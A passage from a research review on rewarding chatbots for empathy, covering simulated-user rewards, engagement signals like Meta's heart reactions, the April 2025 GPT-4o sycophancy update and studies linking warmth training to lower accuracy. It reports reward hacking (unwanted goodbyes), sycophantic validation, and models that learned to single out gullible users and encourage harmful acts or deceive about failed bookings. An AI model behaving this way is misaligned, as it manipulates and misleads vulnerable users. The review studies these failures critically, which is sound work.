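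Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 scenarios and tested it on the Sentient Benchmark, 100 other scenarios from the same simulator. In the best of four training runs, the model wrote out its thinking before each reply. Its average final emotion score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 79.9 of an early 2025 version of GPT-4o, and the share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The same algorithm without the written thinking reached an average of 61.7.

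The researchers gave the model standard tests to see whether it had lost other skills. Its score went from 77.8 to 76.6 on mathematics, from 26.7 to 28.0 on coding and from 70.4 to 68.6 on following instructions. These changes are small enough to rule out a general collapse, but the tests don't measure whether the model gives correct information to someone who is upset and hoping for a particular answer.

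Wang and colleagues call this reward "verifiable", but they use the term loosely. In mathematics, a verifiable reward comes from comparing an answer with a known correct one. Here, the simulator derives a score through explicit reasoning from a fixed character and transcript, a process Wang and colleagues describe as deterministic and open to inspection. The score is therefore reproducible, so a developer can rerun a conversation and see which reply lowered the simulated user's mood. But it is still an estimate of how an imaginary person feels when the conversation ends. The researchers cite correlations with a questionnaire on relationships and with ratings of empathy in single messages, which support the score as a measure of perceived empathy but can't show that the chatbot was right.

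The score rewards the chatbot for satisfying each character's hidden intention. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the character believes they did nothing wrong and wants the chatbot to agree, so endorsement scores well whether or not they were blameless. In another 57, the character wants sincere praise for what they did. Together these make up about a quarter of the scenarios. In another 132, the character wants the chatbot to analyse the problem critically or guide them to reflect on themselves, and honesty scores well when they want criticism.

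During training, the chatbot's instructions describe the user as a friend and set the goal as "to improve your friend's mood or to make your relationship with them closer". A closer relationship with a chatbot may comfort a lonely person, but a developer who writes this goal into the prompt has made attachment an aim of training without checking whether it does the user any good.

During training, the model came to use more praise and more "deep empathy", which rose about eightfold in the best run, while advice stayed rare. Wang and colleagues see this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. But their "deep empathy" category includes personal disclosures that agree with the user's view and stories about the supporter's own life, which a chatbot would have to invent, as well as restating the problem and finding the hidden intention. Since they report totals by category, some of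 the increase could be agreement or invention.

The researchers checked for one familiar form of reward hacking and found that the model's gains did not come from writing longer replies. They also built a stricter simulator, which hid the character's aims and responded well to 33.1% of supportive moves instead of 52.4%. Models trained on the stricter simulator did worse, even when tested on it. In that test, the version that wrote out its thinking scored 44.7, while its counterpart trained on the easier simulator scored 59.6. This is probably because a small model seldom gets enough reward from a reserved user to learn from. Developers therefore face an awkward choice, because the easier simulator led to better scores but also responds well to general encouragement that misses what the character wanted.

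### Credit for each turn

A single score at the end of a conversation gives every reply the same credit. If a chatbot listens well for six turns and then makes a clumsy suggestion, training may discourage the listening too. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead scores the change after each turn.

Their simulated user starts with three numbers for unmet needs: to be understood (cognitive), to have feelings acknowledged (affective), and to gain the confidence to act (proactive). Zero on all three means that the needs are fully met, so the distance from that state is

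φ = √(x² + y² + z²)

A judge model estimates how each reply changes the three numbers, and the reward is the distance before the reply minus the distance after it.

Scoring a reply only by how far the user ends up from zero would be misleading. If a careless reply moves a nearly comforted user from 2 to 3, and a skilful one moves a distraught user from 10 to 7, the careless reply scores better because 3 is closer to zero than 7. Scoring by the change in distance gives the careless reply −1 and the skilful reply +3.

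A good question may not bring relief until the user answers it, so Zhang and colleagues also credit each reply with the gains that follow. If a question produces a gain of 0 and the next reply produces a gain of 4, the question's total is 4 when later gains count in full. They compare this total with the totals at the same turn in other simulated conversations, and the immediate gain with the gains at all turns in those conversations. They then train on a weighted average of the two comparisons.

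MICA raised the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 from 68.9 to 84.2 on EMPA, the benchmark its simulator was adapted from. Standard training on whole conversations reached 73.6. On two other tests of emotional intelligence, the gains were under two points each. MICA assigns credit more precisely, but it doesn't change what earns credit. If later gains count in full, the rewards in a conversation add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, because the intermediate distances cancel. MICA's total reward, like RLVER's reward, therefore depends on the simulated user's state at the end.

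The three needs also have equal weight throughout, although someone who has just received bad news may want comfort first and a plan later. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called CARE. Before each turn is scored, a separate model reads the conversation and writes a new rubric, with specific criteria for each need and weights that add up to 1. The reward is the weighted average of the scores.

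A soothing reply might score 0.9 for affective empathy, 0.5 for cognitive and 0.2 for proactive (all numbers are invented). Early in the conversation, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its reward is 0.71. Once the user asks what to do next and the weights change to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the same reply's reward is 0.43. A model trained this way can't rely on reassurance throughout the conversation, which is an advantage over a fixed rubric.

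The rubric weights come from people's preferences. Huang and colleagues first trained the rubric writer on 1,500 examples from emotional support dialogues. They then used 2,800 pairs of replies in which annotators had chosen the better one, and rewarded the writer for rubrics that scored the preferred reply higher and put the most weight on the kind of support that reply used most. If annotators prefer comfort when a user needs to hear about a mistake, the rubric writer will learn to give comfort more weight in those cases.

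### The same models under other judges

Huang and colleagues also retested the earlier methods, all applied to Qwen2.5-7B, on three benchmarks. Each cell lists the scores from the judges DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5, in that order. They reproduced the MICA model themselves.

| Training reward | Sentient Benchmark | EQ-Bench3 | EMPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 / 8 / 32 | 43 / 43 / 32 | 15 / 16 / 23 |
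| PERM | 10 / 9 / 27 | 49 / 47 / 35 | 17 / 15 / 17 |
| RLVER | 47 / 53 / 65 | 44 / 44 / 32 | 26 / 15 / 19 |
| MICA | 79 / 84 / 83 | 51 / 52 / 35 | 52 / 28 / 25 |
| CARE with RLVER | 91 / 99 / 97 | 56 / 60 / 38 | 96 / 84 / 38 |

PERM improved EQ-Bench3 scores but barely changed Sentient Benchmark scores, and under GPT-5.5 it lowered them. RLVER did the reverse. PERM may have gained little on the Sentient Benchmark partly because it trains on single replies, while the benchmark uses long conversations. A developer who had run only the test closest to the training reward would have concluded that empathy had improved in general, even though scores on the other test hardly rose.

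CARE improved on every benchmark under every judge, which is the best evidence here for a broader skill. The size of the improvement is much less certain because it depends on the judge. On EMPA, it was about 80 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and about 15 with GPT-5.5. CARE's training reward came from a smaller DeepSeek model, so CARE may have learned to write replies that DeepSeek models score highly, although the gain was also nearly 70 points with Gemini as judge.

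### Truth and the days after

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she shouted at her brother for losing their mother's ring, and wants to hear that anyone would have done the same. The chatbot tells her so, and she feels better. RLVER would give that conversation a high reward, and MICA would probably record that her needs had been met. Both scores would be the same if she had misplaced the ring herself.

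Simulation could do better on this point because the background stories in RLVER already specify how an event happened, who was involved and what caused the conflict. A developer could check the chatbot's statements against that story and lower the reward when it confirms something false or claims to know something the user never told it. None of these methods does this. PERM's bystander comes closest, but it judges general accuracy and has no record of what happened to the ring.

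What she does next is harder to simulate. She might apologize to her brother that evening, or stop speaking to him and come to rely on the chatbot instead, but the simulation ends with the conversation. A developer could have the simulator continue the story for another month, but it would be making up the consequences of the advice. A model trained on that story would learn to give advice that another model predicts will help.

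## Using product feedback as the reward: reactions, thumbs and return visits

Once a chatbot is on the market, its developer can use feedback from real users instead of simulating them. Users press thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, leave emoji, ask for a different answer, keep typing or come back the next day, and the company can log all of this at very little cost. None of these signals measures empathy directly, but if people leave more hearts on affectionate replies, a model trained to earn hearts will become more affectionate, whether or not the developer wanted that.

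### Longer chats and fewer retries

Makers of companion apps used such signals early. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments at Chai Research, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Ranking replies by hand was slow and expensive, so the researchers took labels from what users did. One label counted a reply as good if the user continued the conversation after it, and another if the user did not press the button for a new version. A small reward model learned to predict these labels. The app then generated four replies at each turn and showed the user the highest-scoring one, so the chatbot itself needed no retraining.

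Irvine and colleagues ran a 30-day A/B test, which compares how groups of users behave when given different versions of a product. The changes below are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

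The reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least for retention, the share of users who come back. A retry is a fairly clear complaint about one reply, but a long conversation may mean either that the user is enjoying it or that the chatbot needed ten messages for something that should have taken two. Factors other than the text also affect these measures. When the researchers delayed each reply by one second, conversations became about 3% shorter. They did not measure warmth, so the results don't show whether the winning replies were kinder, more dramatic or simply better written.

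### Hearts on Meta AI

Much better evidence about tone comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the heart emoji, or "Love Reaction", that users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to a reply by pressing and holding it. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. Hearts cluster in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and what the researchers call "AI bonding".

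They chose hearts because the signal was plentiful at Meta's scale, clearly positive and correlated with retention, which they defined as being active between 8 and 14 days after first using the chatbot. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a user's first-day replies that received a heart was associated with 1.08 times the odds of retention, compared with 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down. If half of new users normally came back, odds 1.08 times as high would mean that about 52% did.

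This correlation is a weak reason to train on hearts. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who already like chatbots may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return. Giving them replies that earn more hearts may not affect whether they return. Hearts also appear on only one message in a thousand, so even a large relative increase would be far smaller than 10 percentage points. The biggest increase in Meta's later tests was 0.028 points. If the correlation were causal, the odds ratio would predict roughly one extra returning user in 19,000 from that increase. The researchers report no retention results from those tests.

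To turn hearts into a reward, they collected a million conversations and oversampled the rare positive cases until 10% of the examples had a heart. They then trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to estimate P[Love], the probability that a reply would get a heart, given up to ten earlier turns. For each example, training minimizes

−log(p) if the user left a heart, or −log(1 − p) if not

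where p is the model's estimate. A Bradley–Terry model compares two replies to the same message, but here each example has only one reply. The reward model therefore has to work out whether a heart was due to that reply, to something earlier in the conversation or to the user's own good mood. In a small experiment on public data, Han and colleagues found that losing the pairs cost only about 3% in accuracy. That experiment started from deliberate judgements of quality, though, so it doesn't show how well the method handles hearts left for other reasons.

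P[Love] predicted hearts well, scoring a reply that had received one above a reply that hadn't about 85% of the time. But it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores because users seldom leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. The researchers tried to filter such cases out of the data, with little success, and relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

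The researchers trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model, varying only the weight on P[Love]. Each version was trained with a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, and both rewards were learned from annotators' judgements. They then randomly assigned Meta AI users to one of the three versions, with about a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
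|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,097 with the moderate version and 1,280 with the aggressive one. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's increase runs from under 1% to about 19%. That range is too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one person may have sent dozens. The evidence for an increase is much stronger for the aggressive version.

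Han and colleagues describe the new tone as "more positive and bubbly", with more exclamation marks and no real change in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Someone who opens a chatbot for company may well want a cheerful companion, and a heart is reasonable evidence that they enjoyed the reply. But the same model also answers people who want a recipe or an explanation of a lab result, and the few users who leave hearts influenced how it talks to everyone.

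The researchers write that they raised hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but their own figures only partly support this. Helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the reward score's zero point is arbitrary. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. The loss on each reply is modest, but it applies to a very large number of replies.

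### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

The aggressive version also responded to unclear messages by wishing users a wonderful day and saying goodbye, sometimes turn after turn. The moderate version did not repeat itself like this, but it answered one user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat.

People often leave a heart at the end of a chat, as they might when texting. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The user's wish to stop led to both the farewell and the heart, but the reward model learned to score farewells highly. In a simple case of reward hacking, the chatbot then learned to say goodbye to users who didn't want to stop.

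Both heart-trained versions also ended their replies with a question about half as often as the baseline. In one published comparison, a user says that the day is going badly. The baseline expresses sympathy and asks, "What's on your mind?" The reply with the higher P[Love] score expresses the same sympathy but replaces the question with a reminder that hard times pass and an offer of support resources. The question would have given the user a chance to explain what was wrong. Some people would rather not be asked, but heart reactions don't show which people those are.

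Rewarding conversation length instead of hearts would have produced a chatbot that prolongs conversations rather than one that ends them too early. Chai's first label treats a reply as a failure if the user leaves soon after it, so a chatbot selected on that label would avoid goodbyes, even welcome ones. Neither signal shows whether the person got what they needed.

The reward model remained fairly accurate. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, and real hearts also rose, though somewhat less. A more accurate predictor would still have learned that people leave hearts when they say goodbye. The researchers limited the problem by trying different weights, and they suggest rewarding hearts only when helpfulness is high, a kind of constraint discussed again under the remedies.

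### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta's experiment was fairly controlled. A few months before the paper appeared, OpenAI gave an unplanned demonstration when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025, and users soon complained of absurd flattery. By 27 April the company had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on 28 April it began restoring an earlier version.

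OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had adjusted the model's personality and "focused too much on short-term feedback", which led to supportive but insincere replies. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that the update had combined several changes, including new uses of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

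Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests that a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but managers relied on the favourable results and released the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

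Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. Four employees said that users preferred one candidate, HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees said the tone team had set up a channel specifically to discuss sycophancy. Both may be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but in that case the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account suggests.

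The choice of HH also shows that a metric can shape a chatbot without being part of the training algorithm. Chai's app generated four replies and kept the one with the best score. OpenAI built several models and kept the one that users liked best and returned to most. If the candidates differ in how much they flatter people, and people respond to flattery, this kind of selection favours the more flattering candidates.

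### What OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI knows firsthand what it added, which tests it ran and what its testers reported, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. Its "early assessment" is that the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model sycophantic. It believes that they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that thumbs data "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

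Reward changes that are harmless individually can cause harm when combined. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest reply 0.10 higher than a flattering one, and each of two new rewards scores the flattering reply 0.06 higher. The honest reply still wins by 0.04 if either new reward is added alone, but the flattering reply wins by 0.02 if both are added. Engineers who tested the new rewards one at a time would miss this reversal. The example illustrates OpenAI's hypothesis but doesn't test it, since the real update also changed things other than rewards. A proper test would compare the same model trained with and without the thumbs reward, as Meta did with hearts. Neither of OpenAI's statements reports such a test.

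Other accounts make it less likely that the new thumbs reward was the only cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that teams inside OpenAI blamed too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. But they also report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described "the last couple of" updates that way. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't explain the sycophancy of the March version.

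*Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. People involved in the training said that OpenAI used these choices heavily to train GPT-4o, under the name "local user preference optimization". Versions trained this way did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked them, and engineers kept using the method despite warnings from some staff. This newspaper account relies mostly on unnamed sources, but it fits Meta's results, where users also left more hearts for a model that was less helpful by annotators' standards.

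OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat personality and reliability problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests looked good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would revise how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but did not say how it would measure that satisfaction.

### Return visits as a yardstick

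Retention is the obvious candidate because companies already record it. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. The company did look at whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back to a product that is useful. It also said it had changed how it used feedback, but gave no details.

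This argument has some merit. A person can enjoy a flattering reply on Monday and find out on Thursday that the advice was bad. That disappointment can show up in the return rate, but not in a thumbs-up given on Monday. In Chai's test, too, the label that lengthened conversations most was not the one that improved retention most, so optimizing for return visits will at least lead to different choices than optimizing for conversation length.

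But HH did well on daily returns, according to employees who spoke to The New York Times, so tracking return visits did not prevent the most notorious sycophantic release so far. People return to a chatbot because it solves their problems, because it is pleasant, out of habit or because they have come to depend on it, and the count does not distinguish between these reasons.

Retention is also hard to train on. An A/B test that measures it takes weeks, and by then a user has read hundreds of replies, any of which might have affected whether they stayed. Han and colleagues could predict several kinds of feedback from the text of replies, but they warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model. Developers who want retention are therefore likely to train on a quicker signal that correlates with it, and Meta chose heart reactions for this reason.

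Commercial pressure also favors chatbots that validate users. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less, and some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Such a goal affects which candidate model a team releases, even though it isn't a training reward.

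When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o altogether on 13 February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, perhaps 100,000 people by Fortune's estimate (2026). Many protested, partly because they found its successor cold. Ignoring them overrides a sincere preference, but training on their clicks rewards whatever they clicked on, which may include flattery as well as warmth.

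### Different replies for different users

Meta's and OpenAI's tests averaged results over all users, which can hide harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model playing the user. In one set of conversations, users described a personal problem and a harmful thing they were tempted to do.

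At first, all the simulated users rewarded encouragement, and the chatbot learned to give it within a few rounds. To make the set-up more realistic, the researchers then had most users reward sensible advice. Only a minority, described in their background information as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, still rewarded encouragement. The chatbot could now earn the highest reward only by treating the two groups differently. Even when the minority was 2% of users, it learned to recognize them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

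Product feedback comes from the user, who reveals a good deal in conversation, including vulnerabilities that the model could exploit. A chatbot with memory can also draw on earlier conversations. A model usually can't exploit a hired labeller's vulnerabilities in this way, because it has no information about who will judge its reply.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language missed much of this behaviour. On these tests, the models trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as before training. An A/B test could miss it too, because the harmful replies would be a small fraction of the total and the people who received them would be pressing thumbs-up. Even when safety examples made up three-quarters of the training data, they hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in these conversations, though they did improve the models' scores on the standard tests. Using another model to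 remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more but had side effects. In a separate task about booking tickets, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk people out of booking instead.

No real people took part in these experiments. Williams and colleagues decided what the susceptible users would reward and wrote the descriptions that let the model identify them, though they report that the result didn't depend on the exact wording. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce selective behaviour when some users reward harmful replies and the model can identify those users. They don't show how many real users reward such replies, or whether any company's chatbot has learned to exploit those who do.

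*Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched real conversations for exchanges with moderate or severe "disempowerment potential", meaning roughly that they could leave users less in charge of their own beliefs and choices. Among the exchanges that users had rated, the flagged ones received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average, for every type of disempowerment examined. Differences in the people or topics involved could explain part of the gap, but a preference model trained on those ratings would still learn from them, as the researchers also warn.

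Williams and colleagues suggest that developers inspect conversations like the ones they train on, especially any flagged by an automatic judge, instead of relying on general tests. In their experiments, a judge detected open encouragement of harm fairly reliably but often missed the subtler steering in the booking task. Outside researchers usually can't do even this check because only the company has the conversations.

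## Whether warmth training makes models less accurate and more agreeable

The rewards described so far give accuracy little weight. An experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that training a model to sound warmer also makes it less accurate, though they note that developers who adjust a model's personality tend to assume it won't. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) reply in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that much of the damage comes from fine-tuning itself and occurs without any added warmth.

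### Warm rewrites and wrong answers

Ibrahim and colleagues sampled 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. They sampled equally from six kinds of request, including factual questions, requests for advice and requests that the chatbot had refused. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the facts, and the researchers checked a sample of 50. The experiment tests strong warmth, since the rewriting prompt called for "extremely warm and genuinely caring messages" in the voice of a closest friend. The prompt appears in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025).

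They fine-tuned five models on the rewrites: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o ("B" stands for billions of parameters). They asked each model 500 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 500 questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), 500 medical exam questions reworded as if the patient were a relative (MedQA) and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation (Disinfo). The models answered in ordinary prose, and GPT-4o marked a reply correct if any part of it matched the right answer, so adding sympathetic remarks could not by itself make a reply wrong.

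Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After adjusting for task and model, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated an average increase of 7.43 points. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task, so the relative increase was large, averaging about 60%. In one published example, the warm GPT-4o was asked which war had the most casualties among those the United States stayed out of. It named the Second World War and added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

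### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

The abstract gives a much larger figure than 7.43, an increase of 10 to 30 points. The results for each model, which Ibrahim and colleagues list in the earlier version, explain much of the difference. The table shows how many percentage points the error rate rose after warm training, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User states a false belief | Both |
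|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

On plain questions, only Mistral-Small's error rate rose by more than 10 points, and Llama-8B's hardly changed. The five increases average 6.8 points, close to the adjusted figure of 7.43. The researchers also tried other contexts, such as anger, high stakes and admiration for the chatbot. Across all of them, the increase reached 10 points in about a third of the combinations of model and context, mostly with Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. GPT-4o's increase stayed below 10 points in every listed combination. "10 to 30 points" fairly describes the worse results, but about 7 points better describes the typical effect.

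### Sadness and false beliefs

When the user's message expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate averaged 11.9 points higher than the originals'. Anger, happiness and closeness to the chatbot did not significantly change the gap, and deference towards the chatbot narrowed it to 5.2 points. Sadness widened the gap for Qwen-32B and both Llama models but narrowed it for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o.

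To test sycophancy, Ibrahim and colleagues added a wrong answer to the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Across all the emotional and social contexts, the warm models' error rate was 11.0 points higher than the originals' when the user stated a false belief and 7.6 points higher when the user stated none. Only the difference, about 3.4 points, measures how much more the warm models deferred to the user, because they were already less accurate without a false belief in the question.

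Ibrahim and colleagues write in a short summary that warm models were about 40% more likely to reinforce incorrect beliefs. This is close to the result when the user suggested a wrong answer and said nothing else personal. In that case, error rates averaged 23.5% for the original models and 32.1% for the warm models, a relative increase of 37%.

### Controls for damage from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can harm a model for reasons unrelated to the tone of the examples. The model may lose skills that the new examples don't exercise (known as forgetting), or it may pick up the format and habits of the new text. Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks for these causes.

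Four of the five warm models scored about as well as before on two standard tests, MMLU for general knowledge and GSM8K for school-level mathematics. The exception was Llama-8B, whose MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 55.2%. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

Reply length explained little of the effect. Warm replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

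In the most informative check, GPT-4o rewrote the replies in the same conversations to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on them. On plain questions, Llama-70B was right 78% of the time before any training, 74% after warm training and 85% after cold training. Qwen-32B's figures were 83%, 73% and 81%. Across all conditions, the effect of cold training on error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall.

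This is good evidence that the conversations and the training procedure did not cause the damage by themselves, at least in these larger models. But the cold replies are not a neutral baseline, because a direct style may make a model more accurate and offset some of the harm from fine-tuning. Llama-70B's gain of seven points suggests this can happen. GPT-4o's cold version also used a lower learning rate (the setting for how much each training step changes the model), so only the two open models give a strict comparison. Mistral-Small, which lost the most accuracy on plain questions, and Llama-8B had no cold versions.

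Finally, the researchers tested three of the models without warmth training, asking for warmth in the system prompt instead (the instructions a model receives before the user's message). A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't erase what the model learned. Qwen-32B still lost 4.1 points of accuracy on plain questions and 9.3 when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70B gained 4.4 points on plain questions and was about as accurate as before when the user stated a false belief. The Nature paper reports losses of up to 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B. Warmth alone can evidently reduce accuracy, but not in every model.

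### The same conversations without the warmth

Shi and colleagues argue that a proper control should leave the replies unchanged. They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and prepared three versions of it. One kept the original replies ("no-tone"), one applied the earlier paper's warm prompt to every reply, and one used a tone that suited the request. They fine-tuned Llama-8B, Qwen3-8B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, each with about 8 billion parameters.

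They then gave the models 11 tests. Both papers report accuracy on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, and the table gives the average drop on each, in percentage points.

| Test | Warm, Ibrahim and colleagues | Warm, Shi and colleagues | No-tone, Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 4.9 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 8.4 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| MedQA | 8.6 | 5.3 | 5.0 |

The no-tone models lost about as much as the warm ones. Excluding a counselling test that rewards empathy, Shi and colleagues' results allow 30 comparisons between warm and no-tone training. The warm version scored higher in 16, lower in 11 and the same in three. If a small model lost six points after warm fine-tuning, a developer could not assume that the warmth caused the loss.

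The warm versions of Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B still scored below the no-tone versions on TriviaQA, MedQA and a test of medical reasoning, though only by one to four points. For DeepSeek-R1, the no-tone version did worse than the warm one on most tests. On TriviaQA, the no-tone version's score fell from 49% to 35%, while the warm version's fell to 44%. DeepSeek-R1 normally works through a problem before answering, and training it to imitate ShareGPT's replies, which contain no such working, may have disrupted this process.

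The two papers' results on sycophancy are hardly comparable. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about politics, philosophy and research on which the user had already expressed an opinion. Most such questions have no agreed answer for the model to abandon. The models also sided with the user in 94% to 96% of cases before any fine-tuning, so they had little room to become more agreeable. The finding that warm models give way to users more often on matters of fact therefore still stands, and its main control is the cold rewrites.

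### Why one control degraded and the other did not

The cold rewrites and the no-tone replies both come from ShareGPT conversations, so subject matter cannot explain why the no-tone control lost accuracy while the cold control mostly kept it. The wording might explain it, because GPT-4o wrote the cold replies and older versions of ChatGPT wrote the no-tone ones. A model trained to imitate an older chatbot may pick up its weaknesses. Shi and colleagues do not discuss the cold control, which is a serious omission in a reply to the experiment that included it.

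Shi and colleagues also trained their models more heavily. They used 15,870 conversations once, while the earlier experiment used 1,617 twice, so their models had nearly five times as much exposure. They also doubled the learning rate. Their models were smaller than the earlier experiment's Qwen-32B and Llama-70B, which have four to nine times as many parameters. In that experiment, the model whose MMLU score fell was the one with 8 billion parameters.

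The tests also differ, even where they share a name. Shi and colleagues made MedQA and TruthfulQA multiple-choice and required an exact match on TriviaQA, so a correct answer in different words could fail. In conversation, warmth would be expected to cause errors by leading a model to soften a correction or go along with a mistake, and a model has little opportunity to do either when it picks from a list of options.

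Llama-8B's GSM8K scores show how much the format matters. Before any fine-tuning, the model solved 77% of the problems when Ibrahim and colleagues let it write out its working, but only 39% when Shi and colleagues asked for a bare number in a fixed format. The warm prompt raised the 39% to 65%. Shi and colleagues think the prompt's detailed instructions helped the model organize its reasoning. Such changes are weak evidence of what a model has forgotten or remembered.

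Shi and colleagues may also have told their warm models to suppress the style under study. On ten of 11 tests, the scores they report for Llama-8B before fine-tuning match its scores under a system prompt that told it to avoid emotional language, and they probably tested the fine-tuned models under the same prompt.

Heavier training of smaller models most likely caused the no-tone losses, but the published results can't confirm this because the papers share no controlled condition. Llama-8B allows a partial check, since both groups trained it on warm replies. In the earlier experiment, its error rate hardly changed on plain questions but rose by 13 points when a sad remark came before the question. If the model still answers the plain question correctly, it has not forgotten the fact. Cold training did not produce this pattern. With a sad remark, Qwen-32B lost 20.8 points after warm training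 but only 0.6 after cold training.

The response to sadness is therefore better evidence that warmth has an effect than the 7.43-point average. It is not conclusive, because heavy fine-tuning of any kind might make a small model easier to distract, and Shi and colleagues did not test their no-tone models with emotional messages.

### Tone matched to the task

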